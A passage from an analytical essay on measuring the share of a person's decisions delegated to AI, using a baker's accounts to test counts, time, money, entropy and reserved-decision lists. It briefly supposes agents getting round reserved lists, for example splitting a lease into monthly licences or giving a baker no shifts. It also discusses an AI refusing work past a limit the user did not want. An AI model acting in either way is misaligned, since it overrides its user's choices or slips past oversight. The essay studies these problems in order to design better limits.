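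*Gimbel* also shows how a court may treat sales made in steps. Signal had already sold more than $200 million of refining and marketing assets over five years. Quillen called those sales a major restructuring in themselves, but he didn't add them to the new sale. Adding them would have raised the 26% to roughly 35–40%, depending on whether the company had kept the proceeds.

Quillen distinguished a company that evolves over years from one that sells its whole business at once, because gradual change gives stockholders time to object. Signal's earlier sales even weakened the case for a vote, since they helped make selling businesses part of its ordinary course. If the AI reasoned this way about Ana, her eightieth handover would need less scrutiny than her first. The argument about time to object has some force for her too, since she has had 16 months. But she may never have seen the total,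 whereas stockholders receive annual reports.

US tax law uses the phrase "substantially all" for certain tax-free reorganisations. According to The Tax Adviser, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) takes it to mean 90% of net assets and 70% of gross assets when it issues rulings, while courts look at the facts of each case. The law firm Wood LLP says that assets a company sheds through spin-offs or share buybacks count if they are part of the plan of reorganisation. The IRS made an exception for cash paid out as regular quarterly dividends.

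Grouping steps by plan would catch someone who deliberately split a large handover to stay under a limit, but it would miss the person a share-based limit is mainly for, who hands over one decision after another for convenience, without any plan.

### Samples and separate tallies

Even if Ana accepts a limit of 50%, she needs to know whether she has reached it. Judging who really made each decision takes time, so the bookkeepers might check only a random sample. Suppose AI makes 45% of several thousand decisions and they sample 50. The average sample would contain 22.5 AI decisions, with a standard deviation of

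√(50 × 0.45 × 0.55) ≈ 3.5

The usual normal approximation gives about a 24% chance that the sample will put Ana over 50%. Because a sample contains whole decisions, the exact chance is 20% if the limit triggers at 26 or more AI decisions and 28% if it triggers at 25 or more. With a new sample every month and a trigger of 26, Ana would have a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year.

A sample can also understate AI's share. If the true share were 55%, one sample in five would show less than half. The bookkeepers could avoid most false alarms by warning Ana only when AI made at least 31 of the 50 decisions. Someone at 45% would then get a false alarm about 1% of the time, but someone at 55% would get a warning only about 20% of the time. To keep the original trigger and cut false alarms for someone at 45% to one in 20, the bookkeepers would need to sample about 270 decisions.

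A complete log would remove the sampling error, but only if it covered every AI that Ana uses. Suppose she has one assistant for letters and another for supplies and accounts. Each makes 40 of her 100 decisions, and she makes the other 20. AI makes 80% of the decisions, but each assistant can count only its own 40, so neither reaches a 50% limit. With three assistants making 33 decisions each, she could hand over 99% without a warning.

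If the assistants left each other's decisions out of the total, each would calculate 40 ÷ (40 + 20), or 67%, and warn her. A limit of 25% per assistant, measured against all 100 decisions, would cap the two together at 50%, but it would also stop her from delegating more than 25% if she went back to using one.

A combined tally is the obvious solution, but both assistants would have to record decisions in the same units and follow the same rule for orders that one prepares and the other sends. Their makers might be competitors unwilling to share data. Ana might also not want either company to hold a full list of her decisions, so she could keep the tally on her own device. She would then have to give it to each new assistant, or that assistant's count would start from zero.

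### Whose limit it is

If Ana wants to delegate 80% of her decisions because she would rather bake than write letters, an AI that refuses to take on more than 50% overrides her choice about her own affairs.

*Assistant or Actor?* (2026), a study of students who used a general-purpose AI agent, gives this objection some support. The students allowed the agent wide latitude for advice and low-stakes work, but wanted it to ask before doing anything irreversible or visible to other people. They objected to actions they hadn't authorised rather than to incorrect output. The study recommends treating the user as the ultimate authority and letting her set autonomy in detail, whereas a limit on S is a single setting for everything. The students didn't mention totals, but people who judge an agent task by task have little occasion to notice a total, so this doesn't show that they wouldn't care.

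One reply is that Ana can set the limit herself in advance, so that the AI follows her instruction when it stops. The delegation envelope in *Toward a Science of Intent* could include this limit. An action falls inside the envelope only if it meets all the conditions on its meaning, the evidence for it, the procedure and the institution's rules. Ana could add the condition that her delegated share stays below 50%.

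But what Ana wanted in January still conflicts with what she wants in October. If she can raise the limit with one tap, it is only a reminder, but if she can't raise it at all, the AI is holding her to a preference she may no longer have. Bratman's argument supports keeping the January limit, because she may keep delegating more once she abandons it. Tenenbaum and Raffman's supports letting her delegate more, provided she stops at an acceptable point. For White, the choice depends on how the new arrangement compares with the one she started from, and the AI could help her judge that by showing her the two side by side.

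A waiting period would be a reasonable compromise. Ana could lower the limit immediately but raise it only after a week, during which she would make any further decisions herself. She would keep the final say but couldn't raise the limit on impulse to get rid of one tedious letter.

Many people would never set a limit, so the software's default would apply to them. If the software refused by default at 50%, the company would have made the choice that the reply was supposed to leave to the user. A default that only reported the share would leave that choice open.

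Ana's consent is also less decisive when her decisions affect other people. If she lets the AI set her bakers' shifts, the bakers may have their own reasons for wanting a person to decide, whatever limit she has chosen for herself.

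## Whether the share survives a new description of the same tasks

Two honest bookkeepers who record the same month should agree on whether Ana is over her limit, whoever sets it. They may disagree about facts, such as whether she read a letter before approving it, which better evidence could settle. They may also disagree only about how finely to divide what they both saw. Whether the AI refuses her next letter should never depend on that second kind of disagreement.

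### The requirement

A record is a list of units, each with a weight, w, and a degree of delegation, d. Splitting replaces one unit with several that together cover the same conduct, and merging does the reverse. A *re-description* is any series of splits and merges that doesn't change what Ana and the AI chose or how they chose it. The verdict is whether S has reached the line, L. If one record is a re-description of another, the verdict must be the same for both.

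S itself can vary, as long as it never crosses L, so what matters is how far a new description can move it.

Some changes that look like re-descriptions are changes in conduct. If Ana stops approving letters one at a time and writes a standing instruction instead, the same 60 letters may go out, but she does less, so it may be reasonable to apply a limit differently to the two months. Adding her accountant's decisions to the list isn't a re-description either, because it brings in conduct the earlier record left out.

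### A plain count can reach any share

Suppose the AI makes m decisions and Ana makes n, with m and n both at least 1. In a plain count every decision has a weight of 1, so S = m / (m + n). If a bookkeeper splits one of the AI's decisions into k, the AI's count and the total both rise by k − 1:

S = (m + k − 1) / (m + n + k − 1)

Ana's part of the total is n / (m + n + k − 1), which shrinks towards 0 as k grows, so S tends to 1. If he splits one of Ana's decisions into k instead, only the total rises:

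S = m / (m + n + k − 1)

This tends to 0.

He can reach any fraction between 0 and 1 exactly by splitting both kinds of decisions. Call the target p/q, where p and q are positive whole numbers and p is smaller than q. He picks a whole number t large enough that tp is at least m and t(q − p) is at least n. He then splits the AI's decisions until there are tp of them, and Ana's until there are t(q − p). The total is tq, so S = tp / tq = p/q. To get 50% from Ana's month, he can use p = 1, q = 2 and t = 80, splitting her 20 decisions into 80 and leaving the AI's unchanged.

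So for any threshold between 0 and 100%, one way of recording the month puts the share above the threshold and another puts it below. The only exceptions are months in which the AI decides nothing or everything.

The descriptions that do the damage can be quite ordinary.

| How the bookkeeper records the month | AI's decisions | Ana's decisions | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| As first listed | 80 | 20 | 80% |
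| Delegated work as two standing instructions | 2 | 20 | 9% |
| Ana's three large commitments as 120 clauses | 80 | 137 | 37% |
| Both of these changes | 2 | 137 | 1.4% |
| Each letter as six choices, such as its tone and its length | 380 | 20 | 95% |

With a limit of 50%, Ana is over it on two of these records and under it on three. Each record is a reasonable way to count. If she told the AI once to handle the post and once to keep the flour coming, two entries match what she remembers doing. A solicitor who negotiated the contracts clause by clause would find it natural to count 120. Counting a single contract by clause would be enough to change the result. If the lease alone has 62 clauses, S is 80 ÷ 161, or just under 50%.

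One could object that the 37% record unfairly counts clauses only in Ana's contracts. Suppose the bookkeeper must count clauses wherever they occur, and each of the 25 supply orders has ten terms. The AI now has 60 letters and 200 terms, and Ana has 50 terms, 12 decisions about prices and staff, and 120 clauses. S is 260 ÷ 442, or 59%. That is over the 50% limit again but below the original 80%, so an 80% limit would still give a different verdict. Letters have no clauses, so someone must also decide what part of a letter counts as one.

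### Splitting in good faith and splitting to stay under the line

The solicitor counts clauses because solicitors work on clauses. A software company whose agent has to stop at 50% might count them to keep the agent's share below that limit. It could also log each batch of letters as one decision by the agent and each box that Ana fills in as one of hers, without making a false entry. A competitor that wanted to show how much the agent had taken over could instead log every choice of word as a separate decision by the agent.

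People respond to other thresholds with the same behaviour. Banks in the United States must report cash transactions of more than $10,000, and it is a crime to break up a deposit to avoid the report. Investigators who suspect this can add the deposits together, because three deposits of $4,000 come to $12,000 however anyone lists them. An auditor can't check a count of decisions this way. If he suspects that someone has inflated the lease to 62 entries, he can merge them into one, but that count is no more correct.

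A rule against strategic splitting would therefore have to rely on motive. An auditor could look for a change in the log's format shortly before Ana reached the line, or insist that this year's records divide the work as finely as last year's. Either check would catch a company that changed its method, but not one that chose a convenient method at the start. Even if everyone kept records in good faith, the mathematical problem would remain, because the solicitor would still get 37% where the first bookkeeper got 80%.

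### When splitting makes no difference

The general formula for S can do better than a plain count, because it allows weights other than 1 and degrees between 0 and 1. Suppose a unit with weight w and degree d splits into parts with weights w₁, w₂ and so on, and degrees d₁, d₂ and so on. S stays the same if

w = w₁ + w₂ + …

d = (w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + …) / w

In words, the weights add up over the parts, and the d of the whole is the weighted average of the parts' d.

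Multiplying the second equation by w gives wd = w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + …, so the parts add the same amount to the numerator of S as the whole did. By the first equation, they also add the same amount to the denominator. The rest of the record is the same, so S doesn't change. Merging reverses this step, so it also leaves S unchanged, as does any series of splits and merges.

A flour order would take Ana 12 minutes of thought: 5 on the mill, 4 on the quantity and 3 on the delivery day. She picks the mill and the AI decides the rest, so d for the whole order is (5 × 0 + 4 × 1 + 3 × 1) / 12, or about 0.58. Counted as one unit, the order adds 7 to the numerator and 12 to the denominator. Counted as three units, it adds the same totals, 0 + 4 + 3 and 5 + 4 + 3.

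Both conditions are necessary for the split to leave S unchanged in every possible month. Suppose the split changes what the unit adds to the numerator from a to a′, and what it adds to the denominator from w to w′. In a month where Ana makes all the other decisions, with total weight W, S goes from a / (W + w) to a′ / (W + w′). These are equal for every W only if a = a′ and, unless a is 0, w = w′. If a is 0, so is a′, and in a month where the AI makes all the other decisions, S goes from W / (W + w) to W / (W + w′), which are equal only if w = w′.

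A plain count breaks the condition on weights because splitting one unit into k parts raises its total weight from 1 to k. Rounding breaks the condition on d. If the bookkeepers credited each order entirely to whoever did most of it, the AI would get all 12 minutes, and a month of 25 such orders would count as 100% delegated. The share would be 58% if the same orders were split into their parts.

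So the requirement is possible to meet, but it requires a quantity that depends on the conduct itself and doesn't grow when someone describes that conduct in more lines.

### Time, money and value at stake

Time is a good candidate for a weight that keeps the share the same when the tasks are redescribed. Weighting by the minutes Ana would take gives a delegated share of 22.5% on all five records in the table. The 60 letters take 300 minutes whether they are recorded as 60 entries, one standing instruction or 360 small choices. The three large commitments take 1,200 minutes, or 10 minutes for each of the 120 clauses.

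This works only if the merged entry carries the full 300 minutes. A bookkeeper who instead enters the ten minutes Ana spent writing the instruction has recorded her giving the instruction and left out the letters.

The minutes are also estimates, because nobody can time decisions that Ana no longer makes. If a form asked her about each of the six choices in a letter, she might enter a minute for each, for a total of six, even if the whole letter would have taken her five. The bookkeepers can prevent that by estimating the time for the whole letter first and then dividing it among the choices. Overlapping decisions are harder to handle. If Ana thinks about flour and prices on the same ten-minute drive, the ten minutes should count once, and somebody has to estimate how much of that time went to each.

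Splitting a €200 flour order into two €100 orders doesn't change the share, because money adds up across purchases. It doesn't add up across the choices within a purchase, since the mill, the quantity and the day each concern the whole €200. If a bookkeeper split all 25 supply orders into those three choices and gave each choice a weight of €200, the orders would count three times over. The AI's total would rise from €4,600 to €12,600, the month's total from €80,000 to €90,000, and S from 5.75% to 14%. To keep S at 5.75%, he would have to divide each €200 among the three choices, and the invoice doesn't show how to do that.

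For research at AI companies, computing power is a better weight because it depends less on how the tasks are described. Pistillo and colleagues propose measuring how much of it agents can allocate to experiments at their own discretion. If a company's experiments use 100,000 chip-hours a month and agents can assign 30,000 of them without approval, the agents' share is 30% whether the company counts the work as one experiment or 500. Anthropic also wants AI companies to measure the allocation of computing power, along with how much AI research AI performs and how well people oversee agents. But computing power is a poor weight for some of the most serious decisions, such as switching off an agent's monitoring, which uses almost none.

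Weighting each of Ana's decisions by the value at stake fails when her choices interact, even though value seems to be the weight she should want. Suppose she can rent a second oven and order extra flour. The oven is useless without the flour, the flour spoils without the oven, and together they earn €1,000. If a bookkeeper values each choice on the assumption that she makes the other, each is worth €1,000 and the total is €2,000, twice what she earns. If he assumes that she doesn't make the other, each is worth nothing and the total is zero.

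In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised a method for dividing a joint gain into shares that always add up to the total. Each input's share is the average amount it adds when it arrives, taken over every order in which the inputs could arrive. The oven and the flour are each assigned €500, so if Ana rents the oven and the AI orders the flour, the AI's share of the €1,000 is 50%.

But suppose the bookkeeper splits the flour order into a quantity and a delivery day, both of which have to be right for the plan to work. There are now three equally necessary parts, and the method gives each of them €333. The parts still add up to the whole gain of €1,000, but the flour order now counts for €667 instead of €500, so the AI's share rises from 50% to 67%. Ana could fix the flour order's value at €500 in advance, so that splitting the order would only divide that amount. She would then be relying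 on her own decision to treat the flour order as one thing, and the method was meant to make that sort of decision unnecessary.

### Information

Information theory has a measure designed to keep the same total when a choice is split into steps. In *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, Claude Shannon (1948) asked how to measure the amount of choice involved when one of several events occurs with known probabilities. He set three conditions for the measure, H. It should change continuously with the probabilities. When all the options are equally likely, it should increase with their number. And when a choice is split into two successive choices, the original H should equal the weighted sum of the H values of the parts.

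Suppose Ana's agent buys from the mill in town half the time, from a mill in the valley a third of the time, and from a mill abroad a sixth of the time. One bookkeeper records a single choice among three mills. Another records a first choice, whether to buy in town, and then a second choice between the other two mills, which arises only half the time and goes to the valley mill with probability 2/3. Shannon's condition requires that

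H(1/2, 1/3, 1/6) = H(1/2, 1/2) + ½ × H(2/3, 1/3)

Shannon proved that the only formula satisfying all three conditions is the entropy, −Σ p log p, multiplied by a constant that sets the unit. In bits, the left side is about 1.46. On the right, the first choice contributes 1 bit and the second contributes half of about 0.92 bits, or 0.46, which gives the same total. A plain count would give one decision on the first description and an average of one and a half on the second.

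Shannon wrote that his theory didn't need the theorem and that the real justification of the definitions would lie in their implications. He was thinking of telegraphs and telephones, where the entropy determines how much capacity a channel needs. Ana's bookkeepers can't rely on that justification, so they have to ask whether bits measure anything she cares about losing.

Entropy is also hard to divide between two people who share the choices. Shannon showed that the entropy of two events together is at most the sum of their separate entropies, and equals the sum only if the events are independent. Suppose the town mill delivers only on Mondays and the valley mill only on Thursdays, and each gets half the orders. The choice of mill carries 1 bit and so does the choice of day, but the two together also carry only 1 bit, because the mill determines the day.

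The correct split takes the entropy of one choice and adds the uncertainty that remains about the other once the first is known. The total is always 1 bit here, but the share depends on which choice is counted first. If Ana chooses the mill and the AI chooses the day, counting the mill first gives Ana the whole bit and makes S 0%, while counting the day first gives the AI the whole bit and makes S 100%. The bookkeepers could count the choices in the order they were made, which is sensible when Ana names a mill on Sunday and the AI then books the only possible day. This rule helps less when the AI fills in the whole form at once and Ana changes one box.

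Measuring the share by entropy also undercounts predictable choices. An agent that always buys from the same mill makes a choice with an entropy of 0, so a perfectly regular agent could make every decision in the bakery and still be assigned a share of zero. Shannon noted that entropy rises whenever the probabilities become more equal, so an agent that picked mills at random would have the largest share.

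Even without these problems, bits would be the wrong weight, because they don't depend on how important a decision is. Shannon set the meaning of messages aside as irrelevant to the engineering problem. In *Brief Excerpts from Warren Weaver’s Introduction*, Weaver explains that the unit of information can describe a choice between the whole text of the King James Bible and the word "Yes". Ana's choice between two equally likely shops is 1 bit, and so is her agent's choice between "Dear" and "Hello" if it uses each half the time.

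The letters would account for almost all of the bits. Shannon estimated that the structure of the language determines about half of what people write in English and that the writer freely chooses the rest. With 26 letters and a space, that leaves roughly 2.4 bits per character, so a letter of 1,000 characters has about 2,400 bits and 60 letters have over 140,000. If each of Ana's 20 decisions were a choice among 1,000 equally likely options, they would come to about 200 bits in all, and S would be 99.9%. Letters to suppliers are more predictable than ordinary prose, but even at a tenth of that rate S would be about 99%.

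### Bertrand's chords

If the records are kept carefully, a share weighted by time or by money stays the same when the same tasks are described differently. But Ana's share is 22.5% by time and 5.75% by money, so she is over a 20% limit on the first measure and under it on the second. Any weights, even made-up ones, would pass this test as long as each task's weight equals the sum of its parts' weights.

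The French mathematician Joseph Bertrand published a puzzle with the same structure in 1889. He imagined an equilateral triangle inside a circle, with its corners on the circle, and asked how likely a random chord of the circle is to be longer than the triangle's sides.

If "at random" means choosing two points on the circumference, we can turn the triangle so that one corner sits at the first point. The chord is then longer than a side only if the second point falls on the opposite third of the circumference, so the probability is 1/3. If it means choosing a point along a radius and drawing the chord through it at right angles to the radius, the chord is long enough when the point is in the half nearer the centre, so the probability is 1/2. If it means choosing the chord's midpoint anywhere inside the circle, the midpoint must fall inside a circle with the same centre, half the radius and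 a quarter of the area, so the probability is 1/4.

All three methods treat the possibilities equally, but one measures them by arc length, another by distance and the third by area. The neutral-sounding rule "count every decision equally" likewise has no definite meaning until somebody says whether each entry, each minute or each euro should count the same.

The physicist Edwin Jaynes argued in 1973 that the chord puzzle does have one right answer. Since the puzzle doesn't mention the circle's size or position, the answer shouldn't depend on them, and he showed that this requirement picks out 1/2. He imagined someone throwing straws at the circle from far away. One might hope to argue the same way about S, by requiring it not to depend on the wording and seeing which measure is left. But Alon Drory replied in 2015 that requirements like Jaynes's can lead to any of the three answers, depending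 on the physical procedure one starts from. Throwing darts to choose midpoints gives 1/4, and using a spinner to choose the ends gives 1/3.

The bookkeepers are in a slightly better position than Bertrand's readers, because Ana has a reason for measuring. Minutes of practice are more relevant if she is worried about losing her skills, and euros if she is worried about an expensive mistake. Her purpose helps determine how to calculate S, just as specifying straws or darts determines how to choose the chord. But the requirement itself can't supply that purpose, and a person with both worries may get a different verdict for each.

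### One official list

Another fix is to allow only one description of the tasks. If an official list has an entry for "choosing the flour supplier", both bookkeepers must use that entry, and neither may split it. Everyone who follows the list reaches the same verdict because they all describe the tasks in the same way.

Whoever writes the list then chooses how to describe the tasks, and a small choice can change the share a great deal. Epoch AI considered arranging its list of AI research tasks by the stages of building a model: pre-training, post-training and inference (running the finished model). It decided against this partly because tasks such as writing code for experiments would appear under several stages. Suppose a list has ten tasks and AI leads only the coding, so its share is 10%. If coding appears under all three stages and the other tasks appear once, AI leads 3 of 12 entries,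 or 25%. Epoch AI wants later versions of its list to have less overlap and fewer gaps, which would help with duplicates like this one but wouldn't settle how finely to divide the remaining tasks.

People can also adjust what they do to avoid the entries on a fixed list. If Ana's list includes "setting prices" but not "offering discounts", an agent can leave every listed price unchanged and run a permanent 15% sale without adding to its share. An official list is still much better than letting each company count as it likes, because everyone can see the entries and argue about them before anyone knows who will be over the threshold.

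### A range of descriptions

The bookkeepers could instead accept several descriptions and give a verdict only when all of them lead to the same one. Some philosophers treat vague words this way. A man with no hair is bald under every reasonable definition of the word, so he is bald. Reasonable definitions give different results for a man with thin hair, so there is no definite answer about whether he is bald.

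If every description is admissible, this never produces a verdict in a mixed month, because a plain count can reach any share. The range has to be narrower. Suppose the bookkeepers start from the first list and allow any decision on it to count as anything from 1 to c entries. The lowest possible share comes from splitting all of Ana's decisions as far as allowed, and the highest from splitting all of the AI's:

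lowest S = m / (m + cn)

highest S = cm / (cm + n)

For Ana, m is 80 and n is 20. If c is 3, S lies between 57% and 92%, so she exceeds a 50% limit on every admissible record. If c is 5, S lies between 44% and 95%, so whether she exceeds the limit depends on which admissible record is used.

For someone who is at or over the line on the first list, the largest c that leaves the verdict standing is

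c = (m/n) ÷ (L / (1 − L))

With a limit of 50%, Ana's margin is 4 ÷ 1 = 4, and someone who had delegated 98 of 100 decisions would have a margin of 49. With a limit of 80%, Ana's margin is 1, so splitting any of her own decisions would put her below the limit.

This seems to be the most useful result of a plain count. A margin of 49 means that only a very lopsided record could bring the person under the limit, while a margin of 1 means that the verdict depends entirely on how the bookkeeper describes the tasks. But someone still has to choose c, and there is no sharp difference between allowing 4 and allowing 5. A company that disliked verdicts could argue for a generous range, because a wider range would require the AI to act less often. Ana would need to settle the range before she started and decide what happens to cases in between. Reporting her share as somewhere from 44% to 95% is honest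 enough, but a range that wide is a weak reason to refuse to write a letter.

*Toward a Science of Intent* suggests a test that averages over descriptions instead of requiring them all to agree. A tester rewords the rules of a delegation envelope, changing their meaning minimally or not at all, and compares the actions allowed before and after. Suppose the original wording allows ten kinds of action, and the new wording allows eight of those and two others. The two versions share 8 of the 12 kinds that either allows, so the stability for that rewording is 8/12, or 0.67. The envelope's overall score is the average over many rewordings, and it is low when rewording changes much of what the envelope allows.

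A tester could treat a share-based limit similarly by rewording the description of Ana's month in many ways and reporting how often the verdict changed. The result would depend on which rewordings he tried and how often he tried each, which is Bertrand's problem again, with descriptions in place of chords. *Toward a Science of Intent* accepts this dependence and treats stability as measurable only after someone has defined the set of variations. Averaging over rewordings would at least expose a limit whose verdict changes under half of those a solicitor and a bookkeeper might naturally use.

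### Lists of reserved decisions

An alternative to these repairs is to drop the share and name the decisions that a person must make. Pistillo and colleagues recommend that AI companies disclose which consequential decisions they treat as "non-delegable". Their examples include approving a costly training run, deploying a model inside or outside the company, weakening the oversight of AI agents, and retiring a model. They add that companies should describe any case in which an AI made one of these decisions anyway.

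A reserved list has no denominator, so most new descriptions of the tasks don't change it. If Ana reserves leases, dismissals and recipes, her list stays the same whether her agent's 60 letters count as one decision, 60 or 360. The list can also include decisions that every weight discussed so far would miss. Relaxing the monitoring of an AI agent might take one person two minutes and cost nothing, so it would barely affect a share weighted by count, time, money or computing power. Pistillo and colleagues point out that Epoch AI's list of research tasks also omits this decision, although it includes choosing the next experiment and committing computing power to a large one.

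Companies have been slow to write such lists. According to Pistillo and colleagues, Anthropic is considering whether to require human approval for certain decisions as agents take on more research, but hasn't said which ones.

Describing a task differently can still take it off a reserved list, because the list's entries are descriptions too. Suppose Ana reserves any contract worth more than €10,000. Her agent could replace a €20,000 lease with twelve monthly licences at €1,667 each, none of which would need her signature. A company that reserves costly training runs could approve ten cheap ones, each continuing from where the last stopped. An agent that may not dismiss a baker could give him no shifts. An agent could do these things without scheming. Ana's, for example, might choose monthly licences because the landlord's website offers them.

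*Toward a Science of Intent* deals with the same problem in its envelopes, where steps that are each authorised can be forbidden in combination. An employee may be allowed to draft payment instructions and to approve payments, but not to do both for the same payment. The agent therefore has to check each step and the whole sequence, including the risk that builds up over it. Splitting a large action into safer small ones counts as revising the envelope, so nobody can assume the new version is at least as strict as the old one.

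Checking sequences brings back a small version of the unit problem, because someone has to decide which steps belong together. It is easier to handle here because the amounts in each step can be added up, as investigators do with split cash deposits. If Ana reserves for herself any set of commitments to one landlord that exceeds €10,000 in a year, the twelve licences need her approval because they total €20,000. A company can reserve any chain of training runs whose combined computing power exceeds a set amount. It could also reserve one of the examples from Pistillo and colleagues, using a saved version of a model as the basis for further development. That rule would cover the ten small runs directly, because each run after the first starts from a saved version. For the baker, the rule could cover any change that cuts someone's hours by more than half over a month.

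Merging can defeat a reserved list as well. An agent could bundle the lease with 40 routine orders and ask Ana to approve them all with one tap. She would have approved the lease, as the list requires, without having considered it. Requiring reserved decisions to reach her one at a time would stop the bundling, but she might still tap "yes" out of habit. In the SCHUFA ruling, a court looked past a formal decision-maker for a similar reason. Pistillo and colleagues also warn that the automatic filters some companies use block only actions that somebody has defined as risky, and that users can change the categories and add exceptions.

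Some evasion will always be possible, since no list can include every name for a lease. But an argument about a reserved decision concerns a particular act and its effects. Ana can check the baker's hours on the rota to see whether her agent has in effect dismissed him, though she can't tell from the rota whether it contains one decision or thirty.
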